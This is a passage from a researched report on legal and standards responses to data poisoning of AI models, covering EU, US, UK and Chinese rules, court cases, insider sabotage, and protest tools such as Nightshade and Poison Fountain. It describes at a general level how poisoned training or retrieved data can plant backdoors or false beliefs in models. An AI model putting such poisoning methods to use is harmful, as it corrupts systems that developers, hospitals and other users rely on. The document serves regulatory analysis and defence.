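The warnings a company receives in return weaken the commercial objection that sending one helps rivals. If the five developers are equally likely to be the one that notices poisoning, each will receive, on average, four warnings for every one it sends. But a company could receive warnings and never send any. An exchange could give access only to companies that report, but it would have to verify the reports, or companies could qualify by submitting trivial ones.

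## What laws and official standards require in Europe, the United States and Britain

Most protections against data poisoning are still optional. European Union law requires defences against it, but only for some AI systems, and the requirement does not apply yet. American and British authorities have mostly published advice. Developers and auditors need to know which documents are binding, whom they bind and from what date, and what proof each one requires.

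### The EU's duty to defend against poisoning

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, bans some uses of AI and, among those it allows, sets the strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include software for hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The requirements apply mainly to the provider, the company that sells the system or puts it into use under its own name.

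Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change how they behave. Where appropriate, providers must have measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data (data poisoning) and on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). The article does not specify a method, a detection rate or a limit on the amount of poisoned data.

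The words "where appropriate" are open to interpretation. Unlike a provider that trains on public web text, one that trains only on readings from its own factory could argue that few people could poison its data. It's also unclear whether a dishonest labeller, who has permission to edit the data, counts as an unauthorised outsider. The sentence on poisoning probably includes labellers, because it covers any attack that tries to manipulate the training data, but the duty isn't in force and no court has ruled on the question.

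Article 10, on data governance, requires providers to manage how they collect, label and clean their data and to know its origin. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These requirements cover careless mistakes as well as attacks. Unlike China's standard, the article sets no percentage that an inspector could test against.

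An auditor would look for evidence in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. It must describe where the datasets came from, how the provider obtained and selected them, how they were labelled and cleaned (the Act gives outlier detection as an example of cleaning), and the cybersecurity measures. A company could document all this and still have weak filters, because the Act doesn't require proof that the cleaning caught anything.

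According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027 respectively. The duties themselves have not changed.

A provider that breaches the EU duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower figure applies. Member states can add their own penalties. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* reports that an Italian decree, in force since 30 September 2026, introduced criminal penalties for failing to adopt required technical safeguards or human oversight in high-risk systems. Defences against poisoning could count as such safeguards once the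 EU duties apply.

Most providers of systems for the listed uses will assess their own compliance. Regulators can ask for the documentation, but no outside body has to examine the training data before the system goes on sale.

Suppose a company fine-tunes an existing language model on 50,000 past job applications and sells it in the EU as a tool for ranking applicants. The company is the provider of a high-risk system. It can check the applications by hand, but somebody else chose the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. If the model is Olmo 3, the company can search that data because it is published. If the model's maker keeps the data private, the company depends on what the maker is willing or obliged to disclose.

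The Act partly addresses this by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, covering the information and access the provider needs. But it exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. The publisher of an open dataset would therefore probably have no obligation to the company, even if that dataset was the source of the poisoning.

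### The draft standard for AI cybersecurity

The Act leaves the methods to harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the part of the law it covers. A company can use other methods, but then has to show that they meet the law's requirements.

The relevant draft is prEN 18282, from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. They sent it to their national members for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives its aim as supporting Article 15(5). Clause 10.1 deals with data poisoning under the article's five headings, which roughly correspond to the measures described earlier:

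| Heading in clause 10.1 | A measure that would fit |
| --- | --- |
| Prevent | Admitting only vetted sources; checking hashes |
| Detect | Filtering the data; scanning the model for backdoors |
| Respond | Withdrawing the model; warning its users |
| Resolve | Deleting the affected pages and retraining |
| Control | Limiting what a compromised model could do on a user's computer |

The examples don't come from the draft. Under the draft's definitions, detection can take place during training or after release, and control means containing the consequences of an attack over time.

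Clause 11.4 covers tests of resistance to poisoning, and other clauses cover when to test and the acceptance criteria. According to the contents list, the poisoning measures take up about two and a half pages and the poisoning tests less than one. Less than a page leaves little room for a full test procedure, so companies will probably choose the type of poison, the dose and the detector themselves. An auditor who receives a passing result should ask about all three, because a filter that catches every odd trigger word may miss poison written in ordinary prose.

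The draft defines data poisoning more broadly than Article 15(5). Its definition, adapted from a draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 27090, includes poisoning the data that a model retrieves while answering. If the Pravda network planted a false story for a chatbot to find in a web search, that would count as poisoning under the draft even if the story never reached a training dataset. A provider that only cleaned its training data would therefore address only part of what the draft defines as poisoning.

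Two principles in the introduction limit how much the standard can guarantee. The first lets a provider use another measure if a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", as long as it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. Some flexibility is necessary because the methods for finding backdoors are immature and a small company can't retrain a large model. But a provider might also use this principle to replace a costly scan with a supplier's written promise, and an auditor would have to judge whether that substitute was acceptable.

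Second, the draft standard doesn't guarantee protection against every attack, so a provider could follow it and still sell a poisoned system. A poisoning incident therefore wouldn't prove that the provider had ignored the standard. Conformity is evidence of a reasonable process but not of clean data.

The draft standard, prEN 18282, also leaves ordinary computer security and data governance to other standards. If an intruder broke into a company's storage and added 250 documents, prEN 18282 would cover the documents, while the other standards would mostly cover the break-in. An auditor who checked only prEN 18282 could therefore miss the weakness that let the intruder in.

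### When the draft could take effect

The German enquiry ran from 15 May to 15 July 2026, according to the catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. As of June, CEN-CENELEC planned to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. In September, Luxembourg's public standards portal, Portail Qualité, still listed the draft as under development.

Only one AI Act standard has reached the Official Journal. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, identifies it in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) as EN 18286, which covers quality management systems under Article 17. A European Parliament research note, as summarised by the Cypriot newspaper Politis, dates the standard's publication to October and describes the others as still in development. The European Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025, then by August 2025. The note gives the delay as one reason for postponing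 the high-risk duties.

The enquiry on EN 18286 ended on 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and the standard reached the Official Journal about nine months later. At roughly the same pace, prEN 18282 would get there in about April 2027, more than seven months before the first high-risk duties begin. A negative vote or an objection from the Commission could use up that margin. Testing for poison is also a less settled subject than quality management, so prEN 18282 may attract more objections.

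Speeding up the standards could also weaken them. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure under which a standard that passes its enquiry can skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry are then deferred to the next version. If prEN 18282 followed this procedure, its first edition could keep a weakness in the poisoning tests that someone had already pointed out. Companies following that edition would still get the presumption of conformity once the Official Journal cited it.

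Few outsiders are likely to point out such weaknesses, because DIN sells the full draft from €149.80 and the free sample leaves out the poisoning clauses. That price is trivial for a large company but may put off a volunteer who maintains a public dataset. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, November 2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are written.

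### What makers of general-purpose models owe

Makers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build on, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by that date, they have until August 2027 to comply. None of these duties mentions data poisoning by name.

The closest requirement is the duty to keep technical documentation, which must describe the type and provenance of the training data, how the company obtained, selected and filtered it, and the company's "measures to detect the unsuitability of data sources". Those measures would include a check for compromised sites. The company gives this document to the EU's AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, only on request. Companies that build on the model receive a shorter version, which must also cover the data's provenance and filtering.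 In the hiring example, the provider could learn from it what kinds of source the model's maker had used, but probably not whether they included a particular page.

Companies that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both documents unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Makers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

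Every maker of a general-purpose model, open or closed, must publish a summary of its training content using the European Commission's template. Companies that crawled web pages themselves must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content collected. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For large public datasets, companies mainly have to give the names.

The summary exists mostly to help copyright holders, and it's a poor tool for tracing poison. If a company's crawler collected pages from 10 million domains, the summary would list one million and leave out the nine million smallest, where an attacker with a new or cheaply bought site would probably be. A company that used Common Crawl could name the crawl without listing its domains. Still, the dataset names would help in the case of the five developers, because one that found poison in a public dataset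 could read the others' summaries to see who else had used it.

The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025, which companies can sign to show how they meet these duties. Its transparency chapter includes a form for the technical documentation. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most powerful models and is mostly about assessing and managing large-scale risks. The security measures in that chapter focus on protecting unreleased weights from theft, and those against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering. This is the most direct reference to poisoning in the rules for general-purpose models, but the code sets no test or pass mark for the check.

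Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### ETSI's standard and its British origin

ETSI (2025), a European standards body that works mainly on telecommunications, published a more accessible standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025, and national bodies adopted it over the following weeks. The standard is free to download and covers the security of AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. It builds on the British government's voluntary code of practice on AI cybersecurity and on earlier guidelines from British and American security agencies, according to Wired-Gov, a site that carries British government announcements. The British government planned to update its code to match the standard.

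Its provisions on training data are short but specific. As in the Chinese standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

| Provision | Strength | Use against poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check and sanitise data, and repeat this when the model learns from user feedback | Shall | Covers the weakness behind the Tay and Gmail incidents |
| Document where public training data came from, how the developer obtained it and how the model uses it | Shall | Lets an investigator find affected sources |
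| Record at least the source, such as the page's address, and the date and time of collection | Should | Separates pages from before and after a break-in |
| Include data poisoning when analysing threats | Should | Makes it harder to overlook |
| Release hashes of model components given to others | Shall | Reveals tampering with the model, but not with the dataset |

The standard justifies its rules on records by warning that developers are likely to discover poison only after training, if at all. It explains that the address and time would let them check whether a reported attack was in their data. Those two details mattered most in the brake-fluid example. Oddly, the standard only recommends recording them. A developer could meet the requirement by writing "Common Crawl, 2026" and have no way of finding the 30 compromised sites.

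EN 304 223 also covers people whom Article 15(5) doesn't reach. Its "data custodians" include any organisation or individual that controls the permissions and integrity of data used in a model. The standard requires them to keep track of their data and be able to authenticate it. The publisher of a list of image links could fit this description, but adopting the standard is voluntary. It also isn't designed for academics who build AI systems only for research, though many widely used datasets come from universities.

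Developers must tell the companies that run their systems about any security threat they can't fix, and those companies must tell users. This would help a customer whose chatbot had a backdoor, but it would not alert other developers who had trained on the same poisoned dataset, since they aren't customers.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) sets no numerical threshold for poisoned data and no penalties. Its Estonian catalogue entry lists no linked EU directive or regulation, so following it doesn't give a company the presumption of conformity with EU law that a harmonised standard would. A hospital buying an AI system could still make the standard a contract term, and also require the supplier to record the web address and retrieval time of every page in the training data.

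Britain has no general AI law that would make any of this compulsory. Its data-protection law does require companies to keep personal data secure. That would cover an intruder altering the customer records used to train a model, but not a false statement on a public web page.

ISO/IEC 27090 is meant to give organisations guidance on security threats to AI systems. The European draft standard prEN 18282 takes its definition of poisoning from ISO/IEC 27090, and its May 2026 text cited that document as still in draft. A company can use such guidance to plan its defences, but it contains no requirements for an auditor to check against.

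### The American agencies' ten steps

In the United States, the most detailed official advice on training data is the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), issued in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends ten steps:

1. Use reliable sources and track provenance.
2. Verify data with hashes during storage and transport.
3. Sign datasets and every later revision.
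4. Process data on trusted infrastructure.
5. Classify data and control who has access.
6. Encrypt it.
7. Store it securely.
8. Use techniques that protect privacy.
9. Delete data securely.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) points out that these controls aren't specific to AI. Steps 6 to 9 mainly keep data secret. Encryption won't help if the page was already poisoned when the crawler saved it. The first three steps and access controls protect better against poisoning.

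The later parts of the guidance address poisoning directly. Developers should sign a dataset when they take it in and check the database's certificate at each training run. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the database. This would detect documents added to the stored data between review and training. Publishers should include a hash for each item on a list of links, and developers should discard any item that doesn't match its hash. The agencies don't discuss how much usable data a strict check rejects. In Carlini and colleagues' test, such a check rejected more than half of the available pictures.

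The agencies also advise buyers to consider demanding a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of "known compromised data". Suppliers can issue such a certificate because it covers only known problems, and nobody could honestly rule out undiscovered poison. But the certificate depends on warnings reaching the supplier, and there is no official public list of poisoned datasets. A supplier that had heard nothing could therefore sign in good faith even if the data were poisoned.

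For organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data properly, the guidance is to avoid it until some form of trust infrastructure exists. Few small developers or university groups could train a language model if they followed that advice.

The agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples, provided there are few of them, so that the model forgets them. The 250-document study, published later that year, casts doubt on this advice. Mixing in more clean data offered little protection, although clean training after the poison weakened some backdoors. A developer who follows the guidance exactly could therefore spend money on extra data and be no safer.

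The guidance also suggests that slow changes in a model's performance usually come from changes in the world, while sudden ones may come from an attacker. This distinction may help with systems that keep learning after release. It won't reveal a backdoor from pretraining, because the backdoor leaves ordinary performance unchanged.

None of this is compulsory. CISA (2025) "encouraged" defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to adopt it. The agencies call filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical, for now, to prescribe exact methods. Ideally, they want the makers of large models to provide test results showing that their filters work, which is more than the EU's binding rules require.

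### NIST, defence contracts and disclosure laws

NIST has no power to punish companies, but other agencies and buyers often build its documents into their own rules. Its 2024 supplement on secure development of generative AI, SP 800-218A, recommends analysing training data for signs of poisoning and tampering before use, and tracking the data's provenance where known. The attack catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues gives developers common terms for the threats. Neither document specifies how well a detector must perform.

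Defence contracts could turn such advice into an obligation. Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year told the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must address supply chain risks, including data poisoning, and the Pentagon is meant to build it into its procurement rules. The section binds the Pentagon, so a supplier has to act only when the requirements appear in its contract, which would also set the consequences of failing to meet them, such as losing the contract.

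Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. The summary covers the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of items, the period of collection, any use of synthetic data, and whether the developer cleaned or modified the data and why. The law applies to systems released since 2022, with exemptions for some security, aviation and defence uses.

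A developer could satisfy the cleaning item with a sentence about removing spam and duplicates. The law doesn't require a search for poisoned data, a list of web pages or evidence that the cleaning worked. It also sets no penalty, so enforcement would probably rely on California's general law against unfair business practices.

State laws on the most powerful models carry stronger penalties but focus on catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing these risks and to report serious safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights, but the law has no equivalent requirement for training data. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

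An outside audit under a law of this kind would usually check whether a company had followed its own framework. If the framework didn't mention poisoned data, the auditor could find full compliance without looking at the dataset. A legislature could change this by adding one requirement, that the framework describe how the company protects the integrity of its training data.

### The rules compared

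China's national standard is in the last row for comparison.

| Rule | Binding? | Who is covered | Evidence of protection | Measurable threshold for poison | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Documents on data origin, cleaning and security | None | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
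| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, since 2 August 2025 | Makers of these models | Public summary; private documents on request | None | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| prEN 18282 | No, still a draft | Providers that choose to follow it | Documented measures and poisoning tests | No fixed number in the Act; clause 11.9 covers acceptance criteria | None of its own |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No | Developers, operators and data custodians | Records of public data sources; data checks | None | None |
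| ISO/IEC 27090 | No, guidance | Any organisation | None | None | None |
| NSA, CISA and partners | No | Mainly government, defence and critical infrastructure | Signatures, hashes and supplier certificates, all recommended | None | None |
| NIST SP 800-218A | No, unless a contract requires it | Developers of generative AI | Analysis of data for poison, recommended | None | None of its own |
| US defence act, section 1513 | Yes, for the Pentagon | Suppliers, through their contracts | Whatever the contract specifies | None in the act | Depends on the contract |
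| California AB 2013 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | Developers of generative AI offered in California | Public description of datasets and cleaning | None | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | Published risk framework; nothing on data integrity | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| China's GB/T 45652 | No, a recommended standard | Public generative AI services | Source records and sample results | None; its 5%, 96% and 98% limits count prohibited content | None of its own |

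Legislators have good reason not to set a threshold for poisoned data, since the experiments so far don't support a single safe number. A minimum detection rate, measured by planting new poisoned examples in a copy of the data, would be easier to justify. The binding rules don't prevent a regulator from asking for the result of such a test, but a company could produce all the required paperwork without ever running one.

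A company that sells in several of these places can use one set of records for most of them. The address and collection time of each page would meet ETSI's recommendation and much of China's standard, and would help with the EU's documentation on provenance. A dated description of each cleaning step would serve the EU and California. Signed hashes would follow the NSA's advice and let the company prove, after an incident, which version of the data it had trained on. The company should collect these details when it gathers the data, because if it waits until December 2027, the pages may have changed or disappeared.

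## Legal action against people who poison data

The laws and standards that mention data poisoning mostly put duties on people who build, supply or buy AI. Prosecutors and victims have to use older laws on computer crime, contracts and damage against poisoners. Legislators wrote the computer-crime laws mainly with intruders in mind, but a poisoner can publish a web page for a crawler to collect, without breaking into any system.

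### What a prosecutor or claimant must prove

| Legal route | Conduct | Permission | State of mind | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, information, code or command | None to cause the damage | Knew of the sending and intended the damage | Impaired data, program or system |
| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3 | Any act in relation to a computer | None for the act, and the defendant knew it | Intended to impair a program or the reliability of data, or was reckless about it | None needed |
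| Chinese Criminal Law, Article 286 | Deleting, altering or adding data or programs, or interfering with a system | Conduct broke state regulations | Deliberate | Serious consequences, such as losses of 10,000 yuan |
| Contract or website terms | Breaking a term the defendant agreed to | Depends on the agreement | Usually irrelevant | Loss resulting from the breach |
| Civil claim for damage | Interfering with property or business, or carelessness | Usually none | Depends on the claim | Actual damage, traced to the defendant |

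The CFAA defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, which covers a dataset that an intruder has altered. No court seems to have decided whether the definition also covers a model that a developer trained on a poisoned page. A first offence can bring up to ten years in prison if losses reach $5,000 in a year or the act causes another listed harm, such as a threat to public health. The cost of investigating counts as loss, so even a small developer could reach the threshold. For example, one person needs about 170 hours to read 10,000 fine-tuning examples, which would cost $5,100 at $30 an hour. Victims can also sue under the CFAA, usually by proving the same level of loss.

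Under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, British prosecutors don't have to prove that the poisoning did any damage, and they can prove recklessness instead of intent. The maximum sentence is ten years. Section 3 gives victims no right to sue, so a British developer seeking compensation would have to bring an ordinary civil claim.

Two Chinese cases, both published as guidance for lower courts, lead to different conclusions about poisoning. In one, officials in Xi'an blocked air-pollution samplers with cotton yarn so that a monitoring station recorded false readings. The court convicted them of damaging a computer system, although they had corrupted only its input. In the other, the court decided that adding or changing data isn't this offence if the system still works normally. A backdoor leaves a model's ordinary performance unchanged, so a poisoner could rely on the second decision.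 Chinese judicial guidance also expressly covers interference with environmental sampling, but nothing equivalent exists for web crawls.

Two cases about email suggest how courts might treat data that a computer accepts automatically. In DPP v Lennon (2006), a British teenager sent about five million emails to a former employer. The court decided that a company with a mail server consents to receive ordinary email, but not email meant to disrupt the server. In Pulte Homes v Laborers' International Union (2011), a US appeals court let a building company sue a union for intentional damage after the union's supporters flooded the company's phone and email systems. It rejected the claim of unauthorised access because anyone could phone or email the company.

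A developer could similarly argue that it consents to its crawler collecting ordinary pages but not text written to corrupt a model. However, the people in both email cases chose a target and sent it messages, whereas a web page reaches a developer only when somebody's crawler collects it.

### An employee who tampers with training

Lack of permission is easiest to prove when the defendant works for the victim. In United States v Thomas (2017), an appeals court upheld the CFAA conviction of an IT manager who had deleted his employer's backups before leaving. His job gave him full access to the system but not permission to damage it.

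ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, sued its former intern Tian Keyu, accusing him of altering code in June and July 2024 to disrupt model training, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. It asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, another 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* reports that the company had already dismissed him in August 2024 and had called rumours of losses in the millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated".

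This was sabotage of training rather than data poisoning, although people online called it "poisoning". The specific allegations concern code, and none of these reports describes altered training data. The Hong Kong newspaper am730 reports that the sabotage affected one research project and no commercial product. Tian has since admitted that he deliberately disrupted other people's training to free computing power for his own project, which he considered more valuable.

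The court found that Tian had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000) and forfeit his wages, according to UDN's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*. Because ByteDance sued for breach of contract, it did not have to prove a crime, but the court awarded it one-sixteenth of what it had asked for. The financial loss from a disrupted research project is hard to estimate, and the same would be true of the loss from a model that has learned something false without anyone noticing.

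Another Beijing engineer went to prison in what Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026) describes as the city's first criminal case over the destruction of AI models. In the summer of 2024 his company told staff three times that they would lose the right to use its old servers and should move their files to new ones, and he confirmed receiving the message. In September he logged in to the old servers with his existing password and ordered the deletion of another department's files. The command ran for 17 hours before anyone noticed, erasing 89 terabytes of models and training data.

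The engineer who deleted 89TB of AI data claimed he thought the files were useless. Prosecutors found that he had agreed to let an acquaintance use the company's computing power and needed the storage space. More than a month later, he told the acquaintance that he would dare to do it again. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan. Under Chinese guidance, losses of 50,000 yuan normally raise the minimum sentence to five years, which probably explains the long term. The OECD lists the case in a public record of AI incidents as *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026).

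This too was destruction of data, not poisoning. An employee who slipped 50 poisoned examples into a fine-tuning dataset would leave much weaker evidence. Adding examples might be part of the job, so a prosecutor would have to show that the employee added the bad ones deliberately. Records like those in China's annotation standard could identify who wrote each example and when, but the entries would look the same whether the worker was careless or dishonest. The prosecutor would also need evidence of intent, like the engineer's messages.

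### False text on a site that anyone can edit

Someone who plants a false paragraph on Wikipedia or a forum usually has permission to edit the page, but the site's terms may forbid false content. Wikipedia's terms, for example, prohibit posting it with intent to deceive. An AI developer that copied the article normally can't enforce those terms, because the editor's agreement is with the Wikimedia Foundation. The foundation's own loss is small, and it would be more likely to ban the account than to sue.

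A British prosecutor could argue, following Lennon, that the site consented only to honest edits. Section 3 doesn't require the defendant to have had a particular computer or program in mind, so the prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that the text was aimed at one company's model. The prosecutor would still need evidence that the defendant intended to make some program or data unreliable, or knew of the risk. An essay reposted on SoylentNews lists jokes on Reddit as one way to poison data. Someone who posts a joke without ever thinking about crawlers has neither intent nor recklessness, and so shouldn't be guilty of the offence.

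The constitutional protection of speech is another obstacle for American prosecutors. In United States v Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals because falsity alone doesn't remove that protection. A prosecutor would have a better chance against someone who planted a trigger and gibberish, which have no message for human readers, than against someone who planted a false story about a politician.

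The permission argument is weaker still when people write on their own websites. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Despite the title, that speed suggests they found the page through a web search and hadn't learned it in training. The journalist was entitled to edit the site, and the damage was trivial. If the article had contained a false drug dose, the journalist would still have had permission to publish it there, and a prosecution would have depended on intent and harm.

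### Artists who treat their own pictures

Glaze and Nightshade, two free tools from the University of Chicago, make barely noticeable changes to pictures. Glaze makes a model misread the artist's style, so it can't imitate it well. Nightshade makes a model misread the subject, so a model trained on enough treated pictures of dogs may draw something else when asked for a dog. Nightshade is closer to an attack because it can affect what the model draws for everybody, while Glaze mainly protects the artist who uses it.

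An artist needs nobody's consent to post poisoned pictures on a personal site and, unlike a user who submits bad examples through a chatbot, hasn't agreed to any AI company's terms of service. A British prosecutor would therefore struggle to prove an unauthorised act, even if the artist's intention was clear. Nightshade's makers say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive so that developers will buy licences. An artist who shares that aim intends to spoil the models of companies that train on the pictures without a licence.

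Damage would also be hard to prove. An artist with 500 pictures in LAION-5B would account for only one in 11.6 million of its links. If thousands of artists had poisoned their pictures of dogs, the developer would have to work out whose pictures changed the model, and perhaps no single artist's pictures would have been enough to change it. A developer that sued would also have to admit to copying the pictures, which could lead to a copyright counterclaim.

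The result would be different if the artist sold treated pictures to a developer for training without disclosing the treatment. The developer would have paid for usable pictures and could sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* advises buyers to ask for data-integrity warranties, audit rights, deadlines for reporting incidents and a clear allocation of liability. It also counts accidental corruption as poisoning. A warranty that covers both deliberate and accidental corruption spares the buyer from proving intent, but it gives the buyer a claim only against the supplier, not against a third party who corrupted the data earlier.

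In Beijing, a developer suing over a damaged dataset could use an official certificate to show that the dataset was its own. A collection of model cases published by the city's authorities includes a ruling, in a dispute over copying, that such a certificate counts as initial evidence of who holds a dataset and whether they collected it lawfully. In another of the cases, over ticket-buying software, the court accepted that false traffic data had harmed a company's business decisions. This reasoning could help a developer with a poisoned dataset, but the award in that case was only 20,000 yuan.

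### Pages written for crawlers

Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to corrupted material. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reports that people involved in AI development conceived the project and that five took part. According to Futurism, the project's members work for major US AI companies, but this claim comes from one anonymous source who spoke to The Register, a technology news site. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* quotes The Register as saying that the 250-document experiment inspired the project.

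Intent would be the easiest thing to prove in a case against the organisers. A forum thread titled *Poison Fountain* quotes the project's statement of purpose, in which they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence is a threat to humanity and say they want to damage AI systems. They couldn't claim, as an artist could, that they only meant to protect a style.

People who publish poisoned pages could say that they hadn't entered anyone's computer, that site owners had chosen to add the links, and that the crawlers had come uninvited. No public evidence shows that the pages have changed a model. American prosecutors may not need such evidence, because the CFAA also punishes attempts and conspiracies. British prosecutors may not need it either, because section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act doesn't require damage. In China, Article 286 requires serious consequences,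 which would probably prevent a conviction.

The Pulte case is the closest American precedent, because the union also organised many people to act together. An individual site owner who adds a link might have a better defence than the organisers. If the site's instructions tell crawlers to avoid the linked pages, only crawlers that ignore them would collect the poison, which would support the owner's claim to have been protecting the site. If the organisers work for AI companies, their employers might also be able to sue for breach of contract, as ByteDance did.

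### Self-defence, protest and the people in between

Supporters of poisoning argue that AI companies take people's work without asking or paying, that individuals can't realistically stop them, and that poison harms only those who take the work. In the Poison Fountain thread, one commenter compares the project to copy protection that gives real data to companies that pay and poison to those that steal. Another replies that the project's own site describes AI itself as the threat. The objection is fair, because Poison Fountain doesn't offer clean data to companies that pay. The supporters' argument fits Glaze, and it could fit Nightshade.

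A claim of self-defence would probably fail, because self-defence covers immediate threats and the law limits what people may do to protect property. In Katko v Briney (1971), a couple who had set a shotgun trap in an empty farmhouse had to compensate the trespasser it injured. A poisoned picture is far less serious than a shotgun, but the legal objection to traps, that owners can't control whom they hurt, also applies to poisoned data.

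An essay on SoylentNews makes a moral case for data poisoning as civil disobedience, comparing it to Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat and to hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. It cites a description of generative AI as industrial-scale theft from a British creative sector worth £124.6 billion. It adds that philosophers accept that breaking the law can be justified when lawful practices cause serious injustice.

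The comparison with Parks is weak, because she acted openly and accepted arrest. The philosopher John Rawls thought civil disobedience had to be public, with the protester willing to accept the legal consequences, but Poison Fountain's members are anonymous. Other philosophers, such as Candice Delmas, defend some covert resistance, so secrecy doesn't settle whether the poisoning is justified. Artists who announce that they use Nightshade come closer to Rawls's conditions, though they may not be breaking any law.

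A more serious objection is that poisoning can harm people who took no data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage to hospitals, banks and public agencies that use the models. If a poisoned page teaches a model to write faulty code, the fault may end up in a small business's software.

Poison can also spread to developers the protesters don't object to. Many datasets draw on Common Crawl, so a poisoned page could reach the Allen Institute's openly published models as easily as a commercial chatbot. The richest companies can afford licensed data and better filters, which a university group may lack, so a successful campaign might widen the largest companies' lead.

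Opponents add that creators have other remedies. The evidence for this is mixed:

- In February 2025 a US judge ruled that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training on summaries from Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Nover, in *The first AI copyright win is here*, stresses the ruling's limited scope. Ross's product was a search tool for lawyers that competed with the service, not a general chatbot.
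- Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled, however, that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.
- A Beijing court awarded a video platform 5 million yuan against a rival that had copied more than 50,000 videos and their comments. The award compensated the platform for its investment, and not the users who had made the videos.
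- In Britain, some peers tried to force developers to disclose which copyright works they use, but the government resisted. According to Pinsent Masons, lawmakers have since introduced another bill.

Site owners can also block crawlers or divert them. Cloudflare, which protects websites, offers a feature that sends misbehaving crawlers through decoy pages of accurate but irrelevant text. This costs the scraper money without putting false information into AI models.

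Creators have legal remedies, but these are slow and mostly help organisations that can pay lawyers. This is a reasonable argument for letting artists treat their own pictures. It doesn't justify planting false medical advice or faulty code, which doesn't protect the poisoner's own work and may hurt people who had no part in the scraping.

### How far the threat of punishment deters

A page-level record can lead an investigator to the address of a poisoned page, but not necessarily to the person who wrote it. Someone who buys a domain usually leaves payment details, while a commenter may leave only a false name. A comment campaign might need roughly 190,000 attempts. These would leave many traces, but spread across thousands of hosts that have no reason to compare them.

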